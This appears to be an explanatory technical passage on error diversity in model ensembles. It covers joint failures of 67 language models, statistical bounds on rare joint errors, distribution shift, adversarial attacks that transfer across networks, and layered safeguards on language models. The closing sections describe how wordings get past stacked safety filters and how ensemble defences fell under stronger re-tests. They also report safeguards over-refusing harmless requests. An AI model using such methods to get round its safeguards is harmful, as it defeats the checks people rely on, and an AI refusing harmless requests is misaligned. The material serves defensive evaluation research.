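The alternative is the model that Turkmen and colleagues used for language models, known as a Gaussian copula. It gives each member a hidden score on each input and counts an error whenever the score falls below a threshold. In its simplest form,

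score of member *j* = √ρ · *U* + √(1 − ρ) · ξ*j*,

where *U* is a random quantity that all members share, ξ*j* is random noise that affects only member *j*, and both follow the normal distribution. The latent correlation ρ controls how much the members have in common. A low *U* makes an input harder for everyone, but each member can still get it right through its own noise. As the number of members grows, it becomes ever more likely that at least one of them does.

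Both models can reproduce the classifiers that each err on 10% of inputs and share 2% with each partner. The common-shock model needs *s* = 1.2% and *r* = 8.9%, and the hidden-score model needs ρ = 0.27. They agree about pairs but give very different all-wrong rates for larger systems:

| Members | Hidden-score model | Common-shock model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 1.29% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 1.22% |
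| 10 | 0.006% | 1.22% |

With ten members, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 200, although every pairwise score is identical. Chen proves that this ratio grows without limit as the number of members increases.

A third model, from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), gives a different result. It assumes that, with a probability equal to the error correlation, all members are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. In the example, the all-wrong rate is then 1.2% for three members and 1.1% for ten. The paper's stated aim is to isolate the effect of shared errors, not to capture every form of dependence, and the assumption makes the mathematics tractable. But the all-wrong rate depends partly on that assumption, so it can't replace a measurement.

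### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Engineers can use the same right-or-wrong records from which they calculate pairwise scores to count the inputs that every member gets wrong. Chen made this count for 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options, 330 problems had a result for every model. All 67 models got 17 of those problems (5.2%) wrong.

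No rule that outputs one of the models' answers could be right on those 17 problems. The best single model was wrong on about 54, so even a perfect rule could have corrected only about 37 of those errors.

Chen then checked whether pairwise results would have predicted the 17 all-wrong problems. The hidden-score model gave an all-wrong rate of 2.1% with one average latent correlation and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair of models, which is seven or eight problems. A different model, which allows for stronger dependence among extreme failures, gave 2.6%.

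The prediction used the latent correlation, which describes the hidden scores and averaged 0.78. The ordinary error correlation averaged 0.53, and using it instead would have predicted an all-wrong rate of only 0.16%, about a thirtieth of the real rate. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. It is easy to make because both numbers are called correlations, and it is dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is.

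The gap between the predicted and observed rates also grew with the number of models, as the common-shock model predicts. The two rates matched by construction for pairs, but the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one for the full pool of 67.

| Test | Models | All models wrong | Observed rate | Observed rate relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 2.5 times |
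| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 8.3 times |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 3.1 times |

All three results are based on small counts. Chen's 90% range is 1.7 to 3.4 for the MATH-500 ratio and 1.5 to 6.2 for the programming ratio. The ratio is higher for MATH-Hard mainly because the models' latent correlation was lower there, which reduced the prediction, so the higher ratio does not mean that the models failed together more often. With the same correlation as on MATH-500, the MATH-Hard ratio would be 3.3. The two mathematics tests are also closely related, so their results are not fully independent confirmations.

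Chen attributes the excess to a set of problems that all the models get wrong. This explanation fits the pattern, but 17 problems are too few to show that they have a common cause. Errors in the answer key would also produce an excess. Chen reduced this risk in the programming test by keeping only problems whose own accepted solution passed the grader. If a few of the 17 answers were faulty, correcting them would noticeably narrow the gap for mathematics.

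### What happens when the answer options are removed

How often all the models fail together can depend as much on the form of the test as on the choice of models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found that 52 models choosing from a list of options never all missed the same question, out of 130. When 18 models had to answer without the options, they all missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%).

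A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would be wrong less than 1% of the time. With 52 models, this would almost never happen. With many models, the all-wrong rate can therefore be near 0 even on questions that none of them understands, unless they all tend to pick the same wrong option.

Part of the change in Chen's comparison may come from the smaller pool, since 18 models are more likely than 52 to all be wrong. But removing the options also made the questions harder. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% for the 11 models that took part in both versions.

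The count of 10 also depends on how strictly the answers are marked. Five language models judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided. If approval from one judge had been enough, all the tested models would have been wrong on only 3 questions. If approval from all five had been required, the count would have been 19. The 79 questions included only those with a judged answer from every tested model. The omitted questions appeared to be harder, so the rate over the full set could be higher.

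Random guessing can also give hazard detectors a low all-wrong rate. A detector that raised an alarm on a random half of its inputs would catch half of all hazards. Ten such detectors, guessing independently, would all miss only about one hazard in 1,000. But if any one alarm counted, the system would also raise a false alarm on 99.9% of harmless inputs. The all-wrong rate on hazards therefore needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate on harmless inputs.

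### Lower correlation at matched accuracy

Error correlation may still be useful for building an ensemble, despite Chen's results. Across all 455 possible teams of three from 15 models, voting did worse than the team's best member by an average of 10 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 2 points on a mix of easier tests. As in Kim's audit, weaker members often outvoted a stronger one.

Chen therefore also compared two kinds of team at similar accuracy. One used repeated answers from the best single model, with an error correlation of 0.80. The other combined different models that were each right 74% to 86.5% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.42. With three answers per question, the less correlated team was more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 5 percentage points and by 2.7 on average.

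Those 60 divisions show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but they are not 60 independent tests because they reuse the same questions and models. Another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain, and neither that gain nor the 2-point gain on MATH-500 was statistically significant. Chen therefore describes the benefit as supported in one setting, not established. The comparison measured the accuracy of the combined answer, so it provides no evidence that the less correlated team would have a lower all-wrong rate.

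## How much test data does a claim of rare joint error need?

Engineers can count joint errors directly instead of estimating them from pairwise scores. But joint errors are rare in a good system, so even a large test set may contain few or none.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system's true joint error rate is *q*, and engineers draw *n* test inputs independently from those the system will meet in use. The probability that the test contains no joint errors is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time is

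upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

If n tests produce no joint errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the joint error rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. To claim at 95% confidence that joint errors affect fewer than 1 input in 10,000, engineers therefore need about 30,000 tests without one. At 99% confidence, they need about 46,000.

For a hazard detector, *n* is the number of hazards tested. In the previous section, one pair of detectors never missed the same hazard, but the test included only 20. By the exact formula, that result is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to 14%. If hazards make up 2% of the data, collecting 30,000 hazards takes 1.5 million inputs.

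*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes a real test of this kind. The computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands, or events requiring it to shut down the reactor. The aim was to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence, for which the formula requires about 4,600 tests without a failure.

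The formula assumes the tests are independent. Thousands of consecutive video frames from a few car journeys contain much less information than the same number of separate scenes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

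The result also applies only to the version tested. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects malicious traffic, raising its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test items, the retrained network got 784 wrong that the old one had got right, or about 46 in 10,000. They warn that such changes could create new joint failures with another component, so a claim of fewer than 1 joint error in 10,000 would need fresh tests after retraining.

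If joint errors do occur in the test, engineers can use exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limits on the true rate. For a 95% range, the upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time. The same method works for the all-wrong rate of a larger ensemble. For example, Chen's 17 all-wrong problems out of 330 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 8% if the problems are a random sample.

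Even one joint error during testing increases the number of tests needed to support a strong claim. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, engineers need about 47,000 tests if one joint error occurs and 78,000 if three do. They should fix the number of tests in advance, since testing until the upper confidence limit is low enough gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

### Why Q is unstable when joint errors are rare

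Suppose two classifiers each err on 100 of 10,000 inputs. If their errors were independent, the classifiers would share one error on average. The table shows what the engineer would calculate from zero, one or three shared errors.

| Shared errors | Q | Approximate 95% range for Q | Disagreement | 95% range for the joint error rate, per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.94 to 0.77 | 0.0200 | 0 to 3.7 |
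| 1 | 0.00 | −0.76 to 0.76 | 0.0198 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.52 | −0.01 to 0.82 | 0.0194 | 0.6 to 8.8 |

Q rises from −1, its lowest possible value, to 0.52 if the classifiers share three errors in 10,000 inputs instead of none. If their errors were independent, they would share none about 36% of the time and three or more about 8% of the time, so a Q of −1 is weak evidence that they complement each other, and a Q of 0.52 is weak evidence that their errors are dependent. Three shared errors are compatible with the rate expected from independence, 1 in 10,000, and with a rate almost nine times as high.

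Disagreement hardly changes across the table. Because it depends on about 200 inputs, it is easy to estimate precisely but gives little information about the few inputs that both classifiers get wrong.

The ranges for Q come from the logarithm of the odds ratio, which varies more symmetrically from sample to sample than Q does. Its approximate standard error is

standard error = √(1/N11 + 1/N10 + 1/N01 + 1/N00).

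For three shared errors, the odds ratio is 3.13 and its logarithm is 1.14, with a standard error of 0.60. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of −0.03 to 2.31 for the logarithm, or 0.97 to 10.0 for the odds ratio. Converting the odds-ratio limits to Q gives a range of −0.01 to 0.82.

If a cell is empty, the formula divides by zero. The usual correction adds 0.5 to every cell, which changes the estimate of Q for zero joint errors from −1 to −0.35. But the approximation is rough with so few joint errors. An exact calculation for three joint errors gives a range of −0.23 to 0.81.

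When joint errors are rare, 1/N00 is by far the largest term under the square root, so precision depends mainly on the number of joint errors observed. Estimating the odds ratio to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction takes about 23 joint errors. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, observing that many requires nearly 80,000 inputs.

### Multiplying two error rates

Multiplying two classifiers' separately measured error rates gives their joint error rate only if their errors are independent. If each errs on 1 input in 1,000, the product is 1 in a million.

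If a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 tests, the results support a claim that its error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If two classifiers both pass the same 3,000 tests, the results support the same limit for their joint error rate. Multiplying the two individual limits gives 1 in a million, but this assumes that the classifiers err independently. Supporting that figure directly would take about 3 million tests without a joint error. Even if each classifier's error rate were known to be exactly 1 in 1,000, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 1,000.

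Assuming independence is sometimes cautious. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that when failures tend to coincide, the assumption overestimates the chance that at least one component fails, so it overstates the risk to a system that needs every component to work.

Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic for redundant systems, and engineers sometimes try to compensate by using pessimistic error rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a protection system with two channels, which are separate subsystems that can each shut down the plant, so the system follows the any-alarm rule. It was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in a million. The engineers claimed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels, believed both figures to be very conservative, and multiplied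 them. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody had shown that the pessimism about each channel was enough to offset the optimism about joint failures.

### Conservative bounds for two channels

Their alternative is to state the doubt about dependence as a number. Let *d* be the assessor's probability that the channels fail together more often than independence predicts. If they don't, the joint failure rate is at most the product of the channel rates *e*A and *e*B. If they do, it is still at most the rate of the better channel, here A. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is therefore at most

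(1 − *d*) · *e*A · *e*B + *d* · *e*A.

If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, a doubt of 10% gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on their joint failure rate. This is a hundred times the product of the two rates, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

Testing the whole system can then lower the bound. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates this bound by taking the worst result across every set of prior beliefs compatible with what the assessor has stated. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000.

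How much testing a strong claim needs depends heavily on the initial doubt. For channels with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate that a claim of 1 in a million takes 43,667 failure-free demands if the doubt is 10%, but only 1,055 if it is 1%. An assessor who chose 1% without good evidence would therefore skip more than 40,000 tests without justification. As Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest, the method is probably most useful for challenging such claims, because it shows how small the doubt must be for a claim to hold.

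For classifiers, even 10% may be hard to defend, since some inputs are difficult for most of them. With a doubt of 90% and two channel rates of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 9 in 10,000 before testing and only falls to 5.5 in 10,000 after 2,000 clean demands. The second channel then adds little to what the assessor can claim. The calculation treats the channels' own failure rates as known. Its result is a conservative average over possible failure rates, so the true rate could be higher.

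Bishop and Povyakalo's method does not require a stated doubt. They show that failure-free tests of separate channels can be added together under the any-alarm rule. If A passes 1,000 tests and B passes 2,000 others, the upper limit on the pair's failure probability is the same as for a complete system that passes 3,000. The channels need not fail independently, because any input that defeats both would have caused a failure in either set of tests. Under majority vote with three different members, only the two least-tested members count, so 1,000 failure-free tests of each support the same claim as 2,000 of the whole system. However, each channel must pass all its tests, and a classifier with a 1% error rate would almost never do so over thousands of inputs.

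When the individual channels do fail, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini use the whole two-by-two table of the channels' successes and failures (*Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, 2002). In one example, channel A fails on 10 of 10,000 demands and channel B on 5, but never on the same demand. They assume that the channels' true failure rates match these results and that, before testing, every joint failure rate from 0 to 5 in 10,000 is equally likely. There is then a 95% probability that the joint failure rate is at most 2.9 in 10,000 if the assessor uses only the count of joint failures, and at most 1.8 in 10,000 if the assessor uses the full table.

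The table helps because A succeeded in all five cases where B failed, which would be unlikely if A usually failed when B did. It doesn't show that the failures are independent, because independent failures would have coincided only 0.005 times on average, and even a rate many times higher would probably have produced no joint failures. The result also depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. With beliefs concentrated near 2.5 in 10,000, the same table gives 2.7 instead of 1.8.

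Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, give a different argument for a system with two channels, A and B, where B is simple enough that it might contain no faults. If B is perfect, the channels never fail together, and if it isn't, they fail together no more often than A fails. The system's failure rate is therefore at most A's rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. This bound could be useful for a classifier backed up by a short, well-checked program, but it helps little with two trained classifiers, since neither is likely to be perfect.

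### Choosing the best of many candidates

All these limits assume that the engineer chose the system before seeing the test results. Fifty classifiers form 1,225 possible pairs. If every pair has a true joint error rate of 5 in 10,000, each has a 0.7% chance of showing no joint errors on 10,000 validation inputs, so about eight pairs will show none by luck. An engineer who picks one of them and applies the rule of three will wrongly claim a rate below 3 in 10,000.

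The engineer can correct this bias by counting the chosen pair's joint errors on a second held-out set. On another 10,000 inputs, the pair would make about five joint errors on average. But if the engineer dislikes the result and picks another pair, the second set has become part of the selection, and an unbiased estimate requires a third set.

If no more data are available, the engineer can demand stronger evidence from the first set. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among the 1,225 pairs guards against choosing a pair that did well by luck, but it weakens the claim by raising the upper limit for a clean result from 3 to about 10 in 10,000.

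### Errors in the labels

When a test label is wrong and both classifiers are right, the two-by-two table records a joint error. In the example with 100 errors per classifier and one shared error, suppose ten other inputs have wrong labels and both classifiers identify them correctly. The table then has 11 joint errors, Q rises from 0 to 0.83, and the 95% range for the joint error rate becomes 5.5 to 20 in 10,000. More data with the same share of wrong labels would only narrow the range around the wrong value.

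Label errors can also hide joint errors. If both classifiers repeat a mistake in the labels, they are counted as right in the table. This could easily happen if the same people labelled the training and test data.

Bishop and Povyakalo list reliable detection of failures among the conditions for statistical testing. This condition is relatively easy to meet in a simulated nuclear plant, because every simulated event should shut down the reactor. It is harder to meet for a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake, because braking changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers must then reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. They assume in their analysis that the resulting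 labels are credible. They find that records that count failures without separating missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

Engineers can quickly recheck the labels of the recorded joint errors, since there are so few. But this can only lower the count, because it removes false joint errors without finding hidden ones. To find those, engineers would have to recheck the inputs that both classifiers seem to have got right, which are about 98% of the test set in this example.

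## Does diversity measured on ordinary test data hold when inputs change or are attacked?

Confidence limits on a joint error rate hold only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. This condition often fails, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, the weather changes, or someone alters an input to get it past the system.

### When hard inputs become more common

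A change in the mix of inputs is enough to make diversity scores misleading, even if the classifiers behave exactly as before. Suppose again that two classifiers each err with probability 0.01 on easy inputs and 0.5 on hard ones, and that their errors are independent within each group. Only the share of hard inputs changes from row to row:

| Hard inputs | Each classifier errs | Both err | Q | Disagreement | Error correlation |
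|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 10.8% | 5.0% | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

When the share of hard inputs rises from 2% to 20%, joint errors become ten times as common. But Q falls and disagreement rises, so the two classifiers look more diverse by both measures.

Disagreement rises because the classifiers make more errors of every kind, including errors that only one of them makes. The second classifier now errs on 46% of the inputs that the first gets wrong, up from 26%, so it has become a worse check. Q still falls because it compares the second classifier's odds of error on those inputs with its odds of error on the inputs that the first gets right, where its error rate has grown faster in proportion, from 1.5% to 6.5%.

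The error correlation at first correctly rises, from 0.24 to 0.40, as joint errors increase. It then falls to 0.32 when half the inputs are hard, even though joint errors have more than doubled again. If every input is hard, both Q and the error correlation are 0, yet the two classifiers are wrong together on a quarter of them. The double-fault rate rises in every row, but engineers can't calculate it for new inputs until someone has labelled them.

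Engineers can estimate the double-fault rate for a new mix of inputs by measuring it separately for each group of inputs and weighting the results by the groups' new shares. This works as long as the rates within each group stay the same and they can estimate the new shares. It doesn't help with kinds of input missing from the test set.

### How agreement carries over to new data

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar data concerns how often two classifiers give the same label, which engineers can measure without knowing the correct labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared agreement between separately trained neural networks, using hundreds of them, on ordinary test data and on shifted data, which come from a different source or were collected under different conditions.

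Earlier work had found that a network's accuracy on ordinary data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. The relationship is a straight line once both accuracies are on the probit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%:

probit(shifted rate) = slope · probit(ordinary rate) + intercept.

The probit of a rate is the point on the standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. For example, the probit of 95% is 1.64. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows a line too, with almost the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. On six of the eight shifts in their main results, the lines accounted for at least 97% of the variation. An engineer can therefore fit the line for agreement on unlabelled data and use it to estimate accuracy. Where the pattern held, these estimates were off by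 at most 2 percentage points on average.

The fitted lines also give some information about joint errors. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection whose makers tried to repeat the original procedure. If two networks are each right on 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images and agree on 95% of them, the lines predict 87.9% accuracy for each and 88.6% agreement on CIFAR-10.1.

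With more than two labels, these figures don't determine the double-fault rate, but they do limit it. If label disagreement is 1 minus agreement, then

mean error rate − ½ · label disagreement ≤ double-fault rate ≤ 2 · mean error rate − label disagreement.

The double-fault rate is at its lower limit if the two networks always choose the same wrong label when both are wrong, and at its upper limit if they never do. It also can't exceed either network's error rate. For this pair, the rate is between 2.5% and 5% on CIFAR-10 and between 6.4% and 12.1% on CIFAR-10.1, so joint errors become more common. Label disagreement also more than doubles, from 5% to 11.4%. Judged by disagreement, the pair would look more diverse on the data where both networks fail together more often, as with the easy and hard inputs.

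Pairs like this are fairly typical. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), earlier researchers observed that disagreement between separately trained copies of a network accurately estimates their error rate on ordinary data. If the two rates are equal, the lower limit above is half the error rate, so each copy repeats at least half of the other's errors.

The pattern did not hold for the other two shifts. For images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, the line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement, and for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations it accounted for 42%. Accuracy didn't closely follow a line in these cases either. Baek and colleagues point out that engineers can check for a line in agreement without labels, and so detect this failure before relying on the estimates. The matching slopes seem to be specific to neural networks, since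 other classifiers such as random forests didn't show them.

### When classifiers agree on the wrong label

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) later covered a much wider range of shifts, comparing ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. For each data set, they calculated the rank correlation between the predictions and the models' actual accuracy.

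The method based on agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, more than any of the other nine methods. It did best on artificially blurred or distorted images and on close reproductions of the original data, with correlations as high as 0.996. But the correlation was −0.64 on the cancer-tissue images and −0.53 on a set of chest X-rays, where the models it ranked as more accurate tended to be less accurate.

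False cues can produce failures of this kind. In one data set, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Blond people in the training data were mostly women, so networks learned to treat sex as a sign of hair colour and labelled blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Networks that have learned the same false cue will make the same mistakes on these images, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. On this data set, the agreement method had a correlation of only 0.16.

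Yu and colleagues concluded that such cues play a key role in the failures. However, the results for individual groups are imprecise, because the test set included only 180 images of blond men and the correlation was based on 30 models.

### Why an altered image can fool several classifiers

An attacker can deliberately choose difficult inputs. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a neural network mislabel it. An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer.

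The general explanation is that a network combines many small pieces of evidence from all over the image, so thousands of tiny changes that each shift the evidence slightly towards the wrong label can have a large total effect. Networks trained for the same task on similar data rely on many of the same patterns, so changes that mislead one tend to mislead another. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, note that images altered to fool one network more easily fool another when the two are similar, and that the members of an ensemble may still be similar even if they are trained separately.

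An attack on one network does not necessarily work on others. Liu and colleagues report that different networks often give different wrong labels to the same altered image. A system that acts only when its members agree would send such an image to a reviewer. But attackers can alter an image to fool several networks at once, which makes it more likely to fool others too.

A diversity score from ordinary test data doesn't measure how easily attacks transfer between classifiers. The double-fault rate is an average over the test inputs, but an attacker needs only one altered version of an image that fools both classifiers. Two classifiers could share no errors on 10,000 ordinary images and still both mislabel the same altered copy of each one.

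Liu and colleagues proposed using Q, kappa and disagreement to choose ensembles that resist attack. Their preliminary results were promising, but only against attackers who know nothing about the ensemble's members or how it combines them.

### Training members to differ

Pang and colleagues tried to reduce transfer by training the members of an ensemble to give different probabilities to the unlikely labels. For a photograph of a dog, every member should give "dog" the highest probability, but one might divide the rest between "car" and "ship" and another between "cat" and "truck".

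Their measure compares the lists of probabilities that the members give to the wrong labels. For two members, it is

diversity = 1 − cos²(angle between the two lists),

which is 0 if the lists are proportional and 1 if they have no labels in common. They deliberately left out the correct label. Most networks are already right on most inputs, so rewarding them for making different errors would cost too much accuracy. Abe and colleagues later found a similar problem when they rewarded differences between large networks.

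The training loss also needs an entropy term, which rewards the ensemble for spreading some probability over the wrong labels:

training loss = sum of members' losses − α · entropy of the average prediction − β · log(diversity).

Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the ideal solution, because each member would give the correct label a probability of 1, leaving no probability for the other labels.

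They trained ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against several attacks by someone with full knowledge of the ensemble. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy under one standard attack at two strengths:

| Training | Ordinary images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.2% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| With the entropy term | 93.3% | 43.2% | 26.8% |
| With the entropy and diversity terms | 93.4% | 48.4% | 30.4% |

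Accuracy under attack improved a great deal, but most of the improvement came from the entropy term. That term also made the members more diverse, so diversity may still have caused the improvement. On ordinary images, the members' mean error rate rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, although the ensemble became slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under attack improved by only about 5 to 7 percentage points.

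In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), Kariyappa and Qureshi trained members so that the input changes most harmful to one would differ from those most harmful to another. This improved accuracy against attackers without access to the ensemble but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes DVERGE, a 2020 method that trains each member on examples designed to exploit the weaknesses of the others. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes TRS, a 2021 method that makes the members sensitive to different changes and smooths each member so that its output varies less when the input changes slightly.

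Making each network in an ensemble more robust can also make the networks less diverse, so combining them could help less than expected. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this effect from limiting how much each network reacts to small changes in its input. More attacks then transferred between the networks, which reduced the benefit for the ensemble. The thesis proposes a training method called LOTOS to counteract this, and reports that it reduced transfer.

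### How the results held up in later tests

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a classifier's robustness, because a better attack may lower it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a re-test of Pang and colleagues' method in which other researchers ran the attacks for more steps and found the ensemble less robust than the original results suggested.

Many other defences had the same problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

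Combining several weak defences doesn't necessarily produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combined defences were little better than their individual parts against an attacker who adapted to them, even when their designers had chosen the parts to complement each other. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about ensembles in which each member sees a differently transformed version of the image.

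*ATHENA* (2020) reaches a more positive conclusion, that a robust ensemble needs a diverse set of weak defences. This is compatible with the negative results, because diversity could be necessary without being enough. The paper leaves a full study of how diversity affects such ensembles to future work.

A more recent example is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that combines the internal layers of a single network at several image resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because an earlier version had a bug that made the alterations ten times the allowed size. The result isn't direct evidence about DVERGE or TRS, which combine separate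 classifiers.

Later work gives little reason to prefer one diversity objective over another. *Two is Better than One* (2025) tested four, including DVERGE and the methods of Pang and colleagues and of Kariyappa and Qureshi, within the same procedure for building compact ensembles. The results on CIFAR-10 differed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Robustness to attack can also depend on the data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested detectors of faked images and videos. The detectors had been trained on altered examples from several attacks and source models. This variety improved robustness on data like the training set, but the benefit shrank on a different data set. An ensemble might therefore pass an attack test on familiar data but lose much of its protection when the data change.

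*CEAR* (2026) combines diversity training with certified robustness, a guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change the ensemble's answer. Below that size, the guarantee also covers attacks the researchers didn't try. CEAR's test of transfer is weaker evidence, because it measured how attacks on one network at a time affected the ensemble. An attacker who targets all the members together could be more effective.

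### Counting the attacks needed against a group of models

Instead of scoring errors on ordinary data, researchers can ask how many different attacks it takes to defeat a group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define

systemic robustness = smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of the models / number of models.

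Suppose ten models are each vulnerable to some attack. If a single altered input defeats all ten, the score for the whole group is 0.1. If every model needs its own attack, the score is 1. The success rate against each model separately could be 100% in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

Because all members of an ensemble receive the same input, the important case under the any-alarm rule is a single attack that gets past every member. A high score means the search found no such attack, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Finding the smallest set of attacks is too difficult in general, so the search can overestimate the number needed.

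In a test on handwritten digits, groups of networks with different designs and training procedures required more distinct attacks than groups that differed only in their random starting values. The more varied group was also more accurate (99.2% compared with 98.0%), so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then studied distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. When 20 varied digit classifiers learned from the same teacher, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of them fell substantially, while the attacks' success rate against individual classifiers hardly changed. The next table shows the average number of distinct attacks needed to defeat every model in two groups of language models. These models learned first from outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then from outputs of Claude Opus 4.6.

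| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly from one developer | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Part of the decline could come from individual models becoming easier to attack. But in a third group of ten small models, the systemic score for defeating 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. Models from different developers can therefore acquire shared weaknesses after their original training, so engineers who measured an ensemble's diversity before such a change would need to test it again.

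### Three questions about layered safeguards

Developers often protect a language model with several safeguards, such as a filter on incoming text and a classifier that checks the model's answers. The hope is that one safeguard will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that testing this involves three different questions, which earlier work had often confused:

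| Question | What the test holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard separately? | The request, but not its exact wording |
| Do two safeguards fail on one identical input? | The exact input |
| What does the assembled system let through? | Neither, because the test targets the whole system |

Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests on two safeguards. For the same 50 requests, they find one wording that gets past the first safeguard and another that gets past the second. A two-by-two table of requests would contain 50 joint failures and give a Q of 1. But if each safeguard blocks every wording that got past the other, the two never failed on the same input in these tests, though a third wording might still get past both.

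The Q-statistic, disagreement and double-fault rate can describe a pair of safeguards only when a test gives both the same inputs. Even then, the results don't cover a system whose safeguards act in sequence, because one safeguard may change the text before the next one receives it. The inputs that get past all of them can then differ from those that testers would predict from testing each safeguard separately.

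Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and found that no pair was distinguishably more diverse than two repeat runs of one test. Estimates that combined results from safeguards measured separately also understated how much the assembled system let through, in every comparison precise enough to judge. The same method underestimated refusals of harmless requests. On one set, the predicted refusal rate was 60%, but the assembled system refused 83%.
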